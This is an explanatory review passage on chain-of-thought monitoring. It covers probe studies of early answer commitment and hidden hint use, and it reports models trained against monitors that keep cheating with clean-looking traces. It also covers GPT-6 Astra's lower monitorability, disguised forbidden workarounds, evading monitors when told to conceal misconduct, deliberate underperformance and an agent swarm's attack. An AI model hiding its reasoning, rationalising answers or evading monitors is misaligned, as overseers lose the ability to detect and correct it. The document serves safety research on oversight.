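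### Answers that a model settles on early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to study when a model settles on its answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to R1 and gpt-oss-120b, then tried to predict each model's final choice from the opening portion of its trace. They did this in three ways:

- A probe read the activations.
- The researchers cut the trace and forced the model to answer immediately.
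- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and reported which answer it had reached, if any.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods predicted the final choice well from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's choice with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

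On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared the datasets by measuring the difference between the rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The datasets contrasted less for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

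Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing that confidence. The term suggests that the model is putting on a show for the reader, which the results don't establish. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer may still have good reason to check it. The prompt also told Gemini to answer "N/A" until the text was sufficient to predict an answer, whereas the probe could detect a leaning, so the setup accounts for some of Gemini's delay. Still, a long trace on an easy question is poor evidence that the answer required much work.

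The study also counted the points at which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in MMLU traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in other traces. The abstract says such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but they were still about half as common in the consistently confident traces as in the others.

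These moments also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. The pattern varied with the model, the dataset and the number of steps the researchers examined. Reflective phrases therefore seem to indicate how uncertain the model is about a question, as the earlier results on "maybe" suggested, but a particular "wait" may not mark a change of mind.

Probes can save computation by stopping a trace once the model has settled on an answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 at 95% probe confidence on MMLU, it used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold halved token use and kept the same share of accuracy. Stopping with the probe worked far better than the rule that stopped R1 when it repeated a number. But the probe learned to predict the model's final answer rather than the correct one, so its confidence can be just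 as high when the model has settled on a wrong answer.

### The case for monitoring traces

Chain-of-thought monitoring means having people or another model read traces to detect errors or misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models that reason in human language give overseers a rare chance to look for an intention to misbehave. They acknowledge that monitoring misses some misconduct and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that this chance may be fragile because development decisions can make traces less informative.

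Actions alone can be ambiguous. As OpenAI points out, a model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be underperforming deliberately. Its trace may help show which. Outside researchers also used traces to investigate an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the investigation, said it would have been much harder without the traces, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

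*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor that read traces caught more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only actions. But when the researchers trained a model against the monitor too strongly, the model learned to leave its intentions out of the trace and continued to cheat. A developer who penalizes suspicious text in training can therefore end up with a model that still cheats but whose traces look clean.

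### When a task needs the trace

Most hints in the hint experiments gave the answer outright, so the results may weaken the case for monitoring less than they seem to. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested hints that required calculation to follow and found that Google's Gemini models rarely hid their use of them. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the test on 11 models from six families.

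The simple hints stated a wrong option directly. The complex ones encoded it, for example as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is C.

Dhoot measured how often each model followed a hint without disclosing it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points for any model. Models that followed a complex hint wrote out how they decoded it, where a monitor could see it.

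The test used 60 questions per model, all of which the model could usually answer unaided, so it had little need to decode a difficult hint. Dhoot acknowledges that the rate of hidden use might be low because models didn't try to decode the complex hints, not because they were unable to hide their use of them.

A second experiment measured the models' ability directly by comparing how accurately they decoded hints with and without a trace. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without a trace, while most of the other models could not. Almost every model could solve short deduction puzzles without a trace, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed one. A safety argument that relies on a model needing its trace therefore applies only to a particular model and task.

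Even when models could decode a hint silently, they usually disclosed it. The rate of undisclosed use stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task. This is reassuring about current behaviour, but Dhoot warns that models could stop disclosing hints if developers trained them against monitors. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model could write out necessary reasoning in a form that a monitor can't understand.

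### Detecting rationalised answers from activations

When a trace argues for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the model's activations may still contain evidence of the hint's influence. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and on two small ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. It used the paired hint test on multiple-choice questions, with hints pointing to each option in turn.

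A model that gives the hinted answer may have switched to it because of the hint, or may have chosen it anyway. The trace can look much the same in both cases. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to tell the two cases apart and compared the results with those of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the prompt, the full trace, the answer and a description of the hint.

Probes that read the activations at the end of the trace outperformed GPT-5-nano, by a large margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. Probes that read the activations before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the whole trace. These early probes had average AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82 in a harder test, where they also had to recognise cases in which the model would reject the hint.

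The researchers trained another probe to identify which option the hint had favoured. On MMLU questions where the hint was an expert's opinion, the probe's accuracy for one layer of Qwen was 99% at the start of the trace, fell towards the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The traces never mentioned the hint. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The rise probably doesn't just reflect the answer the model is about to give, because the probes could also identify hints the model had rejected.

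The probes had an advantage over GPT-5-nano in this comparison because they were trained on many labelled examples of the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only a description. For two of the three hint types, the researchers also removed traces that contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata", which are the easiest cases for a monitor that reads text. A stronger monitor might close some of the gap.

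A deployer can't collect labelled examples of an influence that nobody has thought to test. Mirtaheri and Belkin say their results still need testing beyond multiple-choice questions with inserted hints. Probes could supplement a monitor for known risks, but this experiment doesn't show that they could replace one.

### Monitoring in late 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. It calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading the trace. In the tests described in the system card, one model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what that model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding problem.

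OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of positive cases caught × share of negative cases cleared

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it clears, so one that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

Averaged across the tests, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier. Most of Astra's decline came from shorter or empty traces. On three tests, the gap between Astra and Sol largely disappeared among longer traces of similar length. A long trace can therefore be a mild warning that an answer is wrong while also giving a monitor more evidence of misconduct. Training a model to write less may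 save money and remove useless repetition, but it can also remove that evidence.

Shorter traces don't explain the whole decline. In one health test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces appeared independent of that opinion. In a coding test, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this wording clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Either way, a monitor that relied on tone could miss the problem.

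Reading the trace can make a monitor miss more violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of violations when given a log of actions and 51% when also given the full trace, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A plausible explanation in the trace may have led the monitor to classify a violation as acceptable. However, OpenAI's report of the result gives neither the number of cases nor a cause, and the miss rates don't show whether false alarms fell. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

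Astra's ability to solve problems without writing a trace could make future monitoring harder. AISI found that, without a trace, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that the estimate may be too high if the problems were in Astra's training data. If the improvement is real, Astra can do more tasks without writing anything a monitor could read.

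Astra also has more control over what it writes. When AISI gave it instructions about the form of its trace, it complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Six months before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented poor control as reassuring. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to conceal misconduct, it sometimes evaded monitors, but in several of those tests a monitor with access to its actions as well as its trace still caught it.

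These changes may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that better text prediction in pretraining and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over the trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is already better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitors in some tests.

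Competition could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written tokens. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

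Training might also make traces more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose rewarding a model when its trace has high mutual information with its output, meaning that knowing the trace greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to evade one. They report better monitorability in all three models whose traces they had deliberately made less informative, and some benefits in models with ordinary traces.

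This reward could help a monitor anticipate what a model will do without revealing why. A trace may contain invented reasons for option B and omit the hint that determined the choice, yet still predict B perfectly.

### What a deployer loses with only a summary

A deployer who receives only a summary can't judge the original trace by its style, because the summary's length and tone depend partly on the system that wrote it. If the provider reports how many tokens the full trace used, the deployer can still order a review queue by length. But the deployer can't count abandoned attempts or expressions of doubt in the original, or check steps that the summary leaves out.

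AISI found that Astra's full traces were generally understandable but compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning than those of earlier models. A polished summary could hide the compression and unclear phrases, so fluency is especially misleading when a deployer sees only the summary.

Omissions from a summary are also ambiguous. If a summary doesn't mention a user's suggested answer, the model may have ignored the suggestion, used it without writing about it, or mentioned it in a passage that the summary left out. Only the full trace can rule out the last possibility. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A deployer's monitor should treat a run without a summary as uninspected, not as a run with nothing suspicious.

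OpenAI monitors the full traces when outside customers use Astra with tools, so a deployer still gets some protection. But the deployer has to trust OpenAI's monitor and can't measure how often it misses misconduct that matters to the deployer's business.

Even specialist evaluators can be restricted in which traces they see and how they analyse them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra's signs of knowing it was being tested with GPT-5.5's. Exame reports that OpenAI also temporarily asked AISI to process full traces using only OpenAI's models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Outside evaluators may therefore need a choice of monitoring models as well as access to traces, particularly if models from one family miss the same problems.
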